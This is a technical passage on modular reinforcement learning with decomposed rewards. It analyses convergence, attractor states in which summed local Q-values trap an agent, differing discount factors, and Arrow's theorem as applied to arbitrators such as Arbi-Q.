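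One step earlier, module 1's target is about 0.9 when left is ahead and 0 when right is ahead. With a learning rate of $1/n$, its value for walking to the fork is the average of its past targets, which is close to 0.9 times the share of visits on which left was ahead. The difference between the two estimates behaves like a random walk, which can stay on one side of zero for longer and longer stretches, so this share never settles and module 1's value keeps varying between 0 and 0.9. Module 2's value makes up the rest, so the sum still converges to 0.9.

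Juozapaitis and colleagues state the theorem in terms of "the optimal policy" and don't mention ties. The theorem also needs the condition that the optimal policy is unique, or at least that tied actions have the same component values. A fixed rule for exact ties, such as always preferring left, wouldn't be enough, because noisy estimates are seldom exactly equal. Ties don't affect the agent's return in the limit, but a user who asked for an explanation of the walk to the fork would get different answers at different times.

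### Modules with different learning rates

A designer might want a module with noisy rewards to learn slowly and another to learn fast, but then their combined updates no longer match those of a single learner. In the earlier numerical example, module 1's target is 1.7 above its current value and module 2's is 0.8 below, so the single learner's target is 0.9 above. The table shows one update of the same two modules with different learning rates.

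| Rate of module 1 | Rate of module 2 | Module 1 moves to | Module 2 moves to | Sum moves from 1 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.85 | −1.4 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.85 | −1.08 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.17 | −1.4 | 0.77 |

With module learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the sum moves as far as a single learner's value would at a rate of about 0.86, which is higher than either module's rate. With the rates swapped, the sum moves away from its target of 1.9, which a single learner's value could not do at any positive rate. Convergence theorems for the single learner therefore no longer apply to the sum.

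Modules can safely learn at different rates while the policy stays fixed, because each converges separately to its correct component value. The difficulty is that the arbitrator changes its policy while some modules lag behind. If the tables do settle, with one clearly best action in every state, each module has its correct value under the arbitrator's policy. That policy is then greedy for its own summed values, so by the optimality proof it is globally optimal. Whether the tables always settle is an open question, which neither the Sarsa theorem nor the arbitrator-greedy theorem resolves.

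Fatemi and Tavakoli's 2022 convergence theorem gives a partial answer and covers a wider class of arbitrator-greedy updates. Their modules can store a transformed value, such as a logarithm, and each module can use a different transformation. Averaging the transformed targets would give wrong values. If an action gives a reward of 1 or 100 with equal probability, its average reward is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10. Their algorithm therefore first moves the ordinary value part of the way to the target, then moves the stored value part of the way to the transform of the result.

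Each stage has its own rate, and the product of the two rates, $\beta$, acts as the learning rate. The values of $\beta$ must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number. The transformation must be strictly increasing or decreasing, the absolute value of its slope must stay between two positive bounds, and its curvature must satisfy a further condition. The errors that drive the updates must also stay bounded. Under these conditions, Fatemi and Tavakoli show that the summed value follows Q-learning with an extra error that shrinks to 0, so it converges to the optimal values with probability 1. If the transformation is a straight line, this extra error is 0 and the method reduces to the ordinary arbitrator-greedy update.

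The theorem requires all modules to use the same discount factor and the same pair of rates, but different transformations still make the modules move by slightly different amounts. The proof shows that a module's effective rate differs from $\beta$ by a fraction of at most $\beta\delta$, where $\delta$ is the ratio of the steepest to the flattest slope, minus 1. For $\delta = 1$, this bound is 10% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1% when $\beta$ is 0.01. The proof thus allows for unequal rates if their relative differences shrink along with the rates. It does not cover a lasting ratio of five to one, as in the table.

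Fatemi and Tavakoli also consider arbitrators whose weights on the modules change during learning. They conjecture, without a formal proof, that learning still reaches the optimum if the weights settle while the learning rates are still large enough and the agent keeps visiting every state and action often enough.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent guarantees for decomposed rewards cover related problems. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the expected outcome by future time step instead of by source of reward, and proves convergence for an off-policy method that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) discusses Q-decomposition as related work, but its guarantee covers reusing what an agent learned under earlier rewards when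 it faces a new reward.

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) bounds the gap between applying GRPO to a combined reward and applying it to each component separately. GRPO, used here to train large vision-language models, generates several responses to one prompt and measures each response's reward relative to the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. The gap arises because the standard deviation of a sum is generally not the sum of the standard deviations.

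Suppose one response earns 10 from the first component and 0 from the second, while another earns 0 and 1. The totals are 10 and 1, so the first response is better. Normalising each component separately turns its two rewards into +1 and −1, so both responses total 0. In this example, the two components rank the responses in opposite orders. The paper attributes the success of one additive design, which rewards accurate answers and correct formatting, to the small covariance between those two rewards.

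Separate normalisation is a more serious departure than unequal learning rates because it changes the relative sizes of the rewards, and therefore which policy is best. Modules with unequal learning rates still have the right targets, although they may not converge.

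## Counterexamples: modules that each learn as if in control

With local Q-learning, each module learns the correct values for an agent that it alone controls, so the arbitrator adds up values of different policies. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) also trace this "illusion of control" to Russell and Zimdars in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*.

The optimality proof compared the two orders of maximum and sum for a single next action. The same comparison holds for whole policies:

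$$\sum_j \max_\pi Q_{j,\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \sum_j Q_{j,\pi}(s,a)$$

In local Q-learning, each module learns the value of its own best policy, as if it controlled the agent. The sum of these values is never lower than the optimal value of the total reward, and it is higher wherever the modules' best policies conflict. This draws the agent towards states in which several goals are still open, even if reaching one means giving up the others.

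### An agent that waits forever

The smallest counterexample, adapted from Laroche and colleagues, has one state and three actions. The agent can wait, take goal 1 for a reward of 1, or take goal 2 for a reward of 0.8. Either goal ends the episode. Module 1 receives the reward for goal 1 and module 2 the reward for goal 2. The discount factor is 0.9. The table compares the values that local Q-learning converges to with the optimal values.

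| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Summed value | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.9 |
| take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| take goal 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Waiting once and then taking a goal would be worth 0.9 if module 1 controlled the agent and took goal 1, and 0.72 if module 2 controlled it and took goal 2. These values sum to 1.62, but earning that much would require the agent to take both goals on the next step, and no policy earns more than 1. The arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum, so the agent waits. Waiting leaves the state and the values unchanged, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects a reward.

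With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, waiting has the highest sum whenever $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$ exceeds the larger reward. In the example, this happens for any discount factor above about 0.556. Laroche and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical paradox that dies because it cannot choose between food and water. Unlike the donkey's two options, the agent's goals are not equally good. Goal 1 is plainly better than goal 2, so a tie-breaking rule would not help.

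Random exploration doesn't correct the values either. If the agent picks one of the three actions at random 10% of the time, it eventually reaches a goal by chance, but its average return is only 0.375. With the optimal values and the same exploration, the average would be 0.99.

The agent can also do worse than collect nothing. Suppose module 1 receives a penalty of 0.6 for each wait. The summed value of waiting falls to 1.02 but is still the highest, so the agent waits forever and its return is $-0.6/(1-0.9) = -6$. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 multiplies the loss by 100 without changing what the agent does. This supports the warning by Juozapaitis and colleagues that the greedy policy for such sums can perform arbitrarily poorly, even with infinite training.

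### Sarsa corrects the values

Suppose the designer keeps these tables, without the penalty, but switches the modules to Sarsa with a step size of 1 and no exploration. Waiting earns no reward, so each module's target is 0.9 times its value for the next action the arbitrator chooses. As long as that action is to wait, every update multiplies both modules' values for waiting by 0.9.

| Update | Next action | Module 1's value of waiting | Module 2's value of waiting | Summed value of waiting |
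|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| 1 | wait | 0.81 | 0.648 | 1.458 |
| 2 | wait | 0.729 | 0.583 | 1.312 |
| 3 | wait | 0.656 | 0.525 | 1.181 |
| 4 | wait | 0.590 | 0.472 | 1.063 |
| 5 | wait | 0.531 | 0.425 | 0.957 |
| 6 | take goal 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The arbitrator chooses the next action just before each update. At the fifth update, the modules' values for waiting still sum to 1.063, so the agent waits once more. That update lowers the sum to 0.957, which is below the value of goal 1, so the arbitrator picks goal 1. The sixth update therefore uses the modules' values for goal 1, which are 1 and 0, and sets their values for waiting to 0.9 and 0.

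The final component values, written as (module 1, module 2), are $(0.9, 0)$ for waiting, $(1, 0)$ for goal 1 and $(0, 0.8)$ for goal 2. Their sums match the optimal values in the first table. Module 1's value for waiting is the same as under local Q-learning, because the arbitrator now does what is best for module 1. The whole correction comes from module 2, whose value for waiting drops from 0.72 to 0.

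The agent waits six times in this episode, and in later episodes it takes goal 1 immediately. A smaller step size slows the correction. At 0.1, each update lowers the summed value of waiting by only 1%, and the agent needs about 50 updates before it stops waiting.

### A plan half carried out

Besides making an agent stand still, overvaluation can lead it to incur a penalty for the first step of a plan that the arbitrator will not finish. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which the modules represent ethical theories. A runaway trolley is about to hit several people. The agent can stop it by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to the guard protecting him. The utilitarian module counts only the people harmed, so it assigns no penalty to the lie. The deontological module, which judges actions by rules, penalises the lie slightly and the push heavily.

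The following numbers are illustrative. Four people are on the track, and the utilitarian module receives a reward of −1 for each person harmed. The deontological module receives −0.5 for the lie and −4 for the push. There is no discounting, and the arbitrator weights both modules equally.

| Course of action | Utilitarian module | Deontological module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | −4 | 0 | −4 |
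| lie, then don't push | −4 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| lie, then push | −1 | −4.5 | −5.5 |

Doing nothing has the highest sum. Under local Q-learning, however, the utilitarian module's value for the lie is −1, calculated as if the push will follow, and the deontological module's value is −0.5, calculated as if it won't. The sum is −1.5, so the agent lies. At the next step, pushing has a sum of −5 and not pushing has a sum of −4, so the agent doesn't push and the lie saves nobody. Under Sarsa, both modules' values for the lie reflect the arbitrator's decision not to push, so they sum to −4.5 and the agent does nothing.

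Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on a grid version of this problem, varying the number of people on the track and the weight of each theory. Their arbitrator also rescales each theory's values so that neither dominates just because it uses larger numbers. With Q-learning, the agent lied without pushing in many cases. With a Sarsa-style update, it did so only rarely, near the boundary between two decisions, and they attribute these cases to slight instability in training. They ran each variant once, so the experiment shows that the error can occur but not how often it would.

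### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues give a general definition of the states in which an agent made of local Q-learners would rather stay than pursue a goal. A state $s$ is an attractor if

$$\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j \max_a Q_j(s,a)$$

where $Q_j$ is module $j$'s value under local Q-learning. The left side is the highest summed value of any action. The right side is the summed value of staying put for one step without a reward, since each module then values the next step as if it will get its own favourite action. Hence a state is an attractor exactly when the agent would stay there if it could.

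The maximum on the left must exclude any action that already keeps the agent in place. Otherwise the two-goal state would not qualify, because waiting is worth 1.62 and both sides would be equal. Without waiting, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.62. The published definition omits this exception, but the staying action is added separately in the accompanying proof.

An attractor can trap the agent even if the agent cannot stay put. In the corridor with rewards of 1 and 0.6, where the agent shuttles between cells 2 and 3, cell 3 is the only attractor. Staying there would be worth 1.337, more than the best available action, going up, which has a sum of 1.296. Since it cannot stay, the agent goes up to cell 2, where the best action leads back down to cell 3. Laroche and colleagues describe larger traps, in which the agent keeps moving through a set of states and never reaches a goal.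 The agent escapes an attractor if the only available actions lead out of it and towards a goal.

### Three fruits and a wall

In the two-goal example, taking one goal destroys the other. Attractors can also occur when the agent could achieve all its goals one after another. Laroche and colleagues place an agent on a grid with a wall directly to the south and one fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. The agent can't move diagonally. Each fruit gives its own module a reward of 1.

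A module whose fruit is $d$ steps away expects a reward on the $d$th move, which is worth $\gamma^{d-1}$ now. If the agent moves north, the northern fruit is one step away and the other two are three steps away. Including the discount for the move itself, the northern module's value is $\gamma$ and the others' values are $\gamma^3$ each. Moving east or west gives the same sum. If the agent pushes against the wall, all three fruits stay two steps away, and each module's value is $\gamma^2$. The agent prefers the wall when

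$$3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ and rearranging gives $(2\gamma-1)(\gamma-1) < 0$, which is true whenever $0.5 < \gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the modules' values sum to 2.43 for pushing against the wall and 2.358 for each real move.

The agent then pushes against the wall forever and collects nothing. An optimal agent collects all three fruits. It reaches the first on its second move and needs four more moves for each of the others, so its return is $0.9 + 0.9^5 + 0.9^9 \approx 1.88$. Local Q-learning overestimates this return because each module's value leaves out the time the agent spends fetching the other fruits. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw an agent trained this way get stuck against a wall in a small grid task called Cliffworld.

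### Conditions that rule attractors out

Laroche and colleagues prove two sufficient conditions for the absence of attractors. The first requires every module to be "progressive", which means that no action is worse for the module than losing one step:

$$Q_j(s,a) \ge \gamma \max_b Q_j(s,b) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Adding these inequalities over the modules shows that every action has a summed value at least as high as staying put, so no state can be an attractor. Scheduling problems can meet this condition if work on one job merely delays the others. The two-goal example fails it because taking goal 2 leaves module 1 with a value of 0, while losing a step would leave it with 0.9. Navigation tasks usually fail it too, because a step away from a goal delays reaching it by two steps, one to go and one to come back.

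The second condition covers tasks with such moves. It applies to a state in a deterministic task, one without chance events, if the agent can undo any action with its next action and no action there gives a negative reward. The state is then guaranteed not to be an attractor if

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. To see why, group the modules by the action each values most. Let $G$ be the total value of the group with the highest total, and $R$ the total for all the other modules. If the agent takes the action that the first group favours, that group keeps its value $G$. Each of the other modules could at worst have the move undone and start again two steps later, so together they keep at least $\gamma^2 R$. Staying put is worth $\gamma(G+R)$. Moving is at least as good if

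$$G + \gamma^2 R \ge \gamma(G+R), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad G \ge \gamma R$$

There are at most $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ other groups and none has a higher total than $G$, so $R$ is at most $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)G$, which gives the bound on $\gamma$.

With four directions of movement, the bound on the discount factor is 1/3, but higher values are sometimes safe. In the three-fruit example, no module favours the wall, so $R = 2G$ and any discount factor up to 0.5 is safe, which matches the earlier calculation.

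With a low discount factor, however, distant goals hardly affect the agent's choices. At 1/3, delaying a reward by five steps cuts its value to 1/243 of the original, so small errors in the value estimates can hide it altogether. In the maze game Pac-Boy, Laroche and colleagues found that a low discount factor worked well until they added noise to the rewards.

### No attractors, but still the wrong order

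In a deterministic task, the absence of attractors does guarantee that, exact ties aside, the agent won't go round in circles for no total reward, as it does in the corridor. Let $W(s)$ be the sum of the modules' highest values in state $s$. If $s$ is not an attractor, and the agent's chosen action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, then $r + \gamma W(s') \ge \gamma W(s)$. Around any closed loop the $W$ terms cancel, so the rewards add up to at least 0, and to more than 0 unless the two sides are equal at every step.

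An agent that sums the values of these modules can still choose a worse plan. Suppose it has two jobs and works on one of them at each step. Job A takes one step and gives a reward of 1, and job B takes two steps and gives a reward of 1.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and each job has its own module. Each step spent on one job delays the other by one step, so both modules are progressive and there are no attractors.

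| First step | Module A | Module B | Summed value | Best achievable return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work on job A | 1 | 1.215 | 2.215 | 2.215 |
| work on job B | 0.9 | 1.35 | 2.25 | 2.16 |

Local Q-learning makes the agent start with job B. One step later, finishing job B has a sum of 2.4 and switching to job A has a sum of 2.35, so the agent finishes job B first. Job A's payment is then delayed by two steps and is worth 0.81. Module A's value of 0.9 allowed for only one step of delay, as if job A would come next. The agent's return is 2.16, while starting with job A would have earned 2.215. Further training won't remove this small loss.

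### The case for local Q-learning

Local Q-learning still has the advantage of stable targets, because changes in the other modules' tables don't affect them. Under the arbitrator-greedy update, such a change can make a target jump.

Because Q-learning is off-policy, a module can also learn from any data that covers the relevant states and actions. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) use this property in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to train many modules in parallel on the same sequence of experience. Sarsa can't learn directly from off-policy data. The arbitrator-greedy update can, but it needs every module's current values to find the greedy action.

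With local Q-learning, each module learns without information from the others, so a designer can train it alone and reuse it in another agent. On-policy values, however, depend on which modules are combined. If the designer of the two-goal agent raises the reward for goal 2 from 0.8 to 1.2, taking goal 2 becomes the best action. Module 1's correct value for waiting then falls from 0.9 to 0, although nothing about goal 1 has changed. With local Q-learning it stays at 0.9, and only module 2 has to learn anything new.

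Local values may also be easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits. The optimal value depends on the best of 120 possible orders in which to visit the fruits, while the summed local value depends only on the distance to each fruit. A neural network of fixed size, trained on 1,000 states labelled with exact values, learned the local values more easily than the optimal ones. It learned faster still with a separate output for each fruit. With perfect values, though, the optimal values led to much better behaviour, and the performance of the local values tended to collapse as the discount factor approached 1, because of attractors. Because the network learned from correct labels rather than its own experience, the test measures only how easily a network can represent the values.

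Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the summed local values generally don't lead to an optimal policy, and they aim instead for a good policy that the agent can learn quickly. That aim is reasonable in a game such as Ms. Pac-Man, which has too many states for any method to learn a separate value for each. It is harder to justify in a task small enough to store every value in a table, because on-policy modules could learn the optimal policy there.

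Modules can have stable targets and train independently without each assuming that it is in control, as long as they agree on a policy in advance. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried modules that all learn the values of a policy that picks every action at random. These values add up correctly because they all belong to the same policy. In the two-goal example, waiting is then worth about 0.77 and the agent takes goal 1. However, such an agent is too cautious near danger. Laroche and colleagues point out that it would avoid crossing a bridge, because its values assume random steps, which would probably take it over the edge.

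Another option is to train the modules separately and correct their values afterwards, as in the Sarsa run above. Rietz and colleagues did this in a navigation task with one module for avoiding an arch-shaped obstacle and another for reaching the top of the map. Their arbitrator gives the obstacle module strict priority instead of adding plain values. Before the correction, the agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got trapped under it, because the goal module's values were still based on a direct path upwards. Rietz and colleagues then updated the goal module for the arbitrator's policy, using only data saved from its separate training and discarding moves that the obstacle module forbids. The values under the arch fell, and the agent learned to drive out and around it.

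## Analysis of the first assumption: rewards that add up

According to the optimality proof, the arbitrator's policy is the best one for the sum of the component rewards. This is what the designer wants only if the component rewards add up to the intended reward, are in the same unit, and are discounted by the same factor in every module. The proof still holds if the sum or the units are wrong, but for a different objective, and it fails if the discount factors differ.

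### Counting every part of the reward once

A designer can always split a reward into parts that add up to it. Modules 1 to $n-1$ can receive whatever rewards seem useful, and the last module receives the remainder, $r_n = r - (r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1})$. The remainder may depend on the whole state even if the other rewards depend on only a small part of it.

A designer can still easily get the sum wrong. Suppose every move in the corridor with exit rewards of 1 and 0.6 also costs 0.1. From cell 1, leaving by the bottom exit takes three moves and is worth $0.81 - 0.271 = 0.539$, while leaving by the top exit takes one move and is worth 0.5, so the agent should go down. The designer might charge the cost to both modules so that each takes the effort into account. The total cost is then 0.2 per move, which makes going down worth 0.268 and going up worth 0.4. The agent therefore goes up, which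 is optimal for the rewards the modules receive but not for the reward the designer intended.

Some objectives are not sums of step-by-step rewards. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two modules' expected returns from cell 1, with no penalty for moving. Any policy that always picks the same action in a given state gives at least one module an expected return of 0. Tossing a coin in cell 1, and going down from the other cells, gives module 1 an expected 0.405 and module 2 an expected 0.3, so the smaller return is 0.3. But for any ordinary reward, some optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state, so no choice of component rewards can express this objective.

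### A shared unit

Multiplying module 2's reward by 10 raises the reward at the top exit from 0.6 to 6. Going up from cell 3 is then worth 4.86 and going down is still worth 1, so the agent goes up from every cell. The best action switches to up at a factor of 1.35 in cell 1, about 1.67 in cell 2 and about 2.06 in cell 3, so a smaller factor can change the plan in only some cells. For any factor $k$, the agent is optimal for $r_1 + k r_2$. Under the original rewards, however, an agent trained with a factor of 10 earns 0.486 from cell 3 when it could have earned 1.

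*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) states that on-policy modules reach the optimal global policy "as long as the reward scales are comparable". The theorem holds for any scales, but comparable scales make the sum a sensible objective. Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to combine modules that different people wrote, and such modules may use very different scales.

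*Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives an example in which a bunny has a wolf and some food to its right. One module is rewarded for finding food and the other for avoiding the wolf. The table shows each module's values before and after a programmer multiplies the food module's rewards by 10.

| | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.62 |
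| Wolf module | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Food module, rewards × 10 | 8 | 6.2 |
| New sum | 7.6 | 7.15 |

The dissertation gives 0.72 where its formula yields 0.62, but with either value the bunny moves left before the change and right, into the wolf, after it. The choice switches at a factor of 7.5. These values assume that each module picks its own best next move, as in local Q-learning, but on-policy values under a fixed policy scale in the same way.

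Simpkins presents the second choice as a failure of the summing arbitrator. But after the change, a meal is worth 10, an encounter with the wolf subtracts only 1, and the bunny reappears after the wolf eats it. Running past the wolf may well be the best policy for those rewards. The arbitrator worked correctly, and the error is in the size of the meal reward relative to the wolf penalty.

The zero point of a reward can matter as well as its unit. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to a module's reward at every step raises all its values by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and changes no choice. The wolf module in Simpkins and Isbell's game receives 0.1 for each safe step and −1 for meeting the wolf. These rewards are therefore equivalent to 0 for each safe step and −1.1 for meeting the wolf. In an episodic task, though, the agent can collect more of the constant by making the episode longer.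 If module 2 in the original corridor receives an extra 0.2 per step, moving back and forth forever is worth $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. Leaving by the bottom exit from cell 3 is worth 1.2, so the agent never leaves.

### A shared discount factor

A designer might have reasons to give modules different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) mentions a household robot that serves a married couple, who may not be equally patient.

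Suppose module 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and module 2 a discount factor of 0.9. At a fork, action A gives module 1 a reward of 1 immediately, and action B gives module 2 a reward of 1 a step later. The component values at the fork are $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 0.9)$ for B, so the arbitrator picks A. One step earlier, the plan to take A is worth 0.5 and the plan to take B is worth 0.81. By that earlier valuation the agent should take B, but it takes A when it reaches the fork.

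Adding the modules' equations now gives

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \sum_j \gamma_j\, Q_j(s', f(s'))\Big]$$

When the modules share a discount factor, $\gamma$ factors out of the sum, leaving $\gamma$ times the summed value of the next action. Here the discount factors differ, so a single $\gamma$ would have to be 0.5 to turn A's summed value of 1 into 0.5, and 0.9 to turn B's summed value of 0.9 into 0.81. The value of a state one step earlier therefore depends on how the sum divides among the modules, but the Bellman optimality equation contains only the sum. The arbitrator also maximises $\sum_j Q_j$ at the fork, although the valuation one step earlier ranks the same actions by $\sum_j \gamma_j Q_j$.

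Sarsa modules do learn accurate values here. Because the arbitrator will take A, they learn to value walking to the fork at $(0.5, 0)$. If the agent could instead collect 0.6 immediately, it would, giving up a plan worth 0.81 because it cannot commit to B.

Pitis gives an example in which such losses repeat forever. Every day, an agent either works or plays. Playing gives the play module a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working gives the work module a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

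| Plan | Play module | Work module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always play | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always work | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| play once, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent prefers to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Learning on-policy doesn't help. Today's action doesn't affect the next state, so playing today gains 0.5 and forgoes 0.3 whatever the agent does later. The summed value of playing is therefore always 0.2 higher, and the arbitrator plays every day for a return of 1. With any shared discount factor, playing every day would be optimal, so the conflict comes entirely from the difference between the two factors.

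Replacing the plain sum with another rule would not solve the problem. Pitis proves that no rule can combine objectives with different discount factors and also meet a few conditions. The preferences for each objective and for the combination must follow the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. If two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. Today's preferences about a choice to be made tomorrow must match the preferences held tomorrow. The rule must also work for any set of objectives, and each objective must affect the result.

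The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The first two conditions force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. Agreement over time then gives the combined value its own Bellman equation with a single discount factor $\gamma$. Take two ways of continuing after the next step, and let $D_i$ be the difference between their values for objective $i$. Discounting before adding must give the same result as adding before discounting:

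$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

If the two continuations are equally good for objective 2 but not for objective 1, then $D_2 = 0$ and $\gamma = \gamma_1$. If they are equally good for objective 1 but not for objective 2, then $\gamma = \gamma_2$, so $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ must be equal. The discount factor may vary from state to state, as long as all the objectives use the same one in each state.

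Pitis solves this by multiplying the weight of objective $i$ by $\gamma_i/\gamma$ after each step. In the example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight of play falls from 1 to about 0.56 after one day, while the weight of work stays at 1. On the second day, playing is worth 0.28 and working is worth 0.3, so the agent plays once, works from then on, and gets the full 3.2.

The agent needs to add only one number per objective to the state, the objective's current weight. If each module's reward is multiplied by this weight, the rewards add up and share a discount factor again, so the optimality proof applies to the enlarged state. The convergence theorem for tables assumes finitely many states, but the weights can keep shrinking forever, so a tabular agent would have to round them.

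Under this solution, the first day's preferences determine what the agent does on all later days. An agent that started yesterday works today, while an otherwise identical agent that starts today plays. As a compromise, Pitis suggests moving the weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step. He regards the choice of the shared discount factor as a normative question and leaves it open.

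### The argument from Arrow's theorem

Even if the modules share a discount factor, the designer must still choose a unit for their rewards. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that there is no ideal way to combine modules with conflicting goals. They treated the modules as voters and applied a 1951 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Simpkins and Isbell list five properties from this argument that an ideal arbitrator should have, and an arbitrator that adds values has four of them.

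| Property | What it requires | Does adding values satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The arbitrator can handle any set of modules | Yes |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers an action, the arbitrator selects it | Yes |
| Independence | The choice between two actions doesn't depend on a third | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Rescaling one module's values doesn't change the choice | No |
| Non-dictatorship | No module always gets its way | Yes |

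Adding satisfies universality because any finite values have a sum, and unanimity because an action that every module values more has a higher sum. It satisfies independence because comparing the sums for two actions uses only the values for those actions, although a module could still change the outcome by reporting exaggerated values. No module is a dictator, since the others can outweigh it if their values differ enough between the actions.

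Scale invariance fails in the earlier example. One module values left, right and straight on at 10, 0 and 8, the other values them at 0, 10 and 8, and the arbitrator goes straight on. If a programmer multiplies the first module's values by 10, left totals 100 and straight on totals 88, so the arbitrator goes left.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), it states that with more than two alternatives, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. For example, simple majority voting fails to produce a ranking when three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular.

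Modules report values, which carry more information. Suppose the three voters are modules with the following values, which produce exactly those rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Module 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The sums rank A first because module 1's values differ far more between the options than the other modules' values do. Adding the values is legitimate only if a value of 1 means the same for every module. Arrow denied that utilities are comparable in this way between people, and wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. He objected that no fact determines how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's. When modules split up a single reward, the designer has already settled how their values compare, because every component value is an amount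 of that reward.

Harsanyi's theorem strengthens the reply. When objectives have values rather than just rankings, and share the same probabilities and discount factor, Pitis's conditions require a weighted sum. But they don't determine the weights, so Bhat and colleagues' argument remains relevant to choosing them. If two programmers write modules independently, neither has specified how much a unit of one reward is worth in units of the other, and this can't be worked out from the modules' tables.

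Simpkins and Isbell's version of the argument also needs a qualification. They define scale invariance as the freedom to multiply a module's values, which is a weaker requirement than using only rankings. If all values are positive, an arbitrator could meet it by multiplying the modules' values together instead of adding them, because rescaling one module multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged. This rule also satisfies unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. But adding a constant to one module's values can change the choice, and the additivity proof has no counterpart for products of returns, so this arbitrator would have no guarantee of global optimality.

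The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way around Arrow's theorem, in which voters grade the options on a common scale and the option with the highest median grade wins. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In the table above, the medians are 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the rule picks B, whose total is half of A's. A rule can therefore meet Arrow's conditions without maximising the total reward.

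### Arbi-Q: an arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship and letting a special module, a "benevolent dictator", make the decision, but they left open how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell supply an algorithm, Arbi-Q, in which the arbitrator is a reinforcement learner with its own reward. One step of Arbi-Q works as follows.

1. The arbitrator looks up the current state in its own table and picks a module.
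2. That module picks an action according to its own values, and the agent carries it out.
3. The arbitrator updates its value for picking that module in that state, using its own reward.
4. Every module updates its table with the action taken and its own reward.

In the bunny's situation, the arbitrator's reward is 0 for meeting the wolf, 1 for finding food and 0.5 for any other step. Simpkins calculates that picking the food module is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.5$, because its move leads to the wolf. Picking the wolf module is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, so the bunny moves left. Multiplying the food module's rewards by 10 doesn't change this, because the module still prefers the same action and the arbitrator never uses its values.

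The exchange rate is now in the arbitrator's reward, though, because someone still has to decide that a meal is worth twice as much as an uneventful step. Simpkins and Isbell describe this as a minor drawback and suggest thinking of the reward as the score in a video game, but they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write such a reward.

Another drawback is memory use. If the arbitrator needs the full state, its table has one entry for each state and module, while a single learner's table has one for each state and action. The bunny, wolf and food can each be in any of 25 cells, which makes 15,625 states. With two modules and four actions, the arbitrator needs 31,250 entries and a single learner needs 62,500. The modules' own tables, with 625 states each, add 5,000 entries to the arbitrator's total. With four or more modules, there would be no memory saving.

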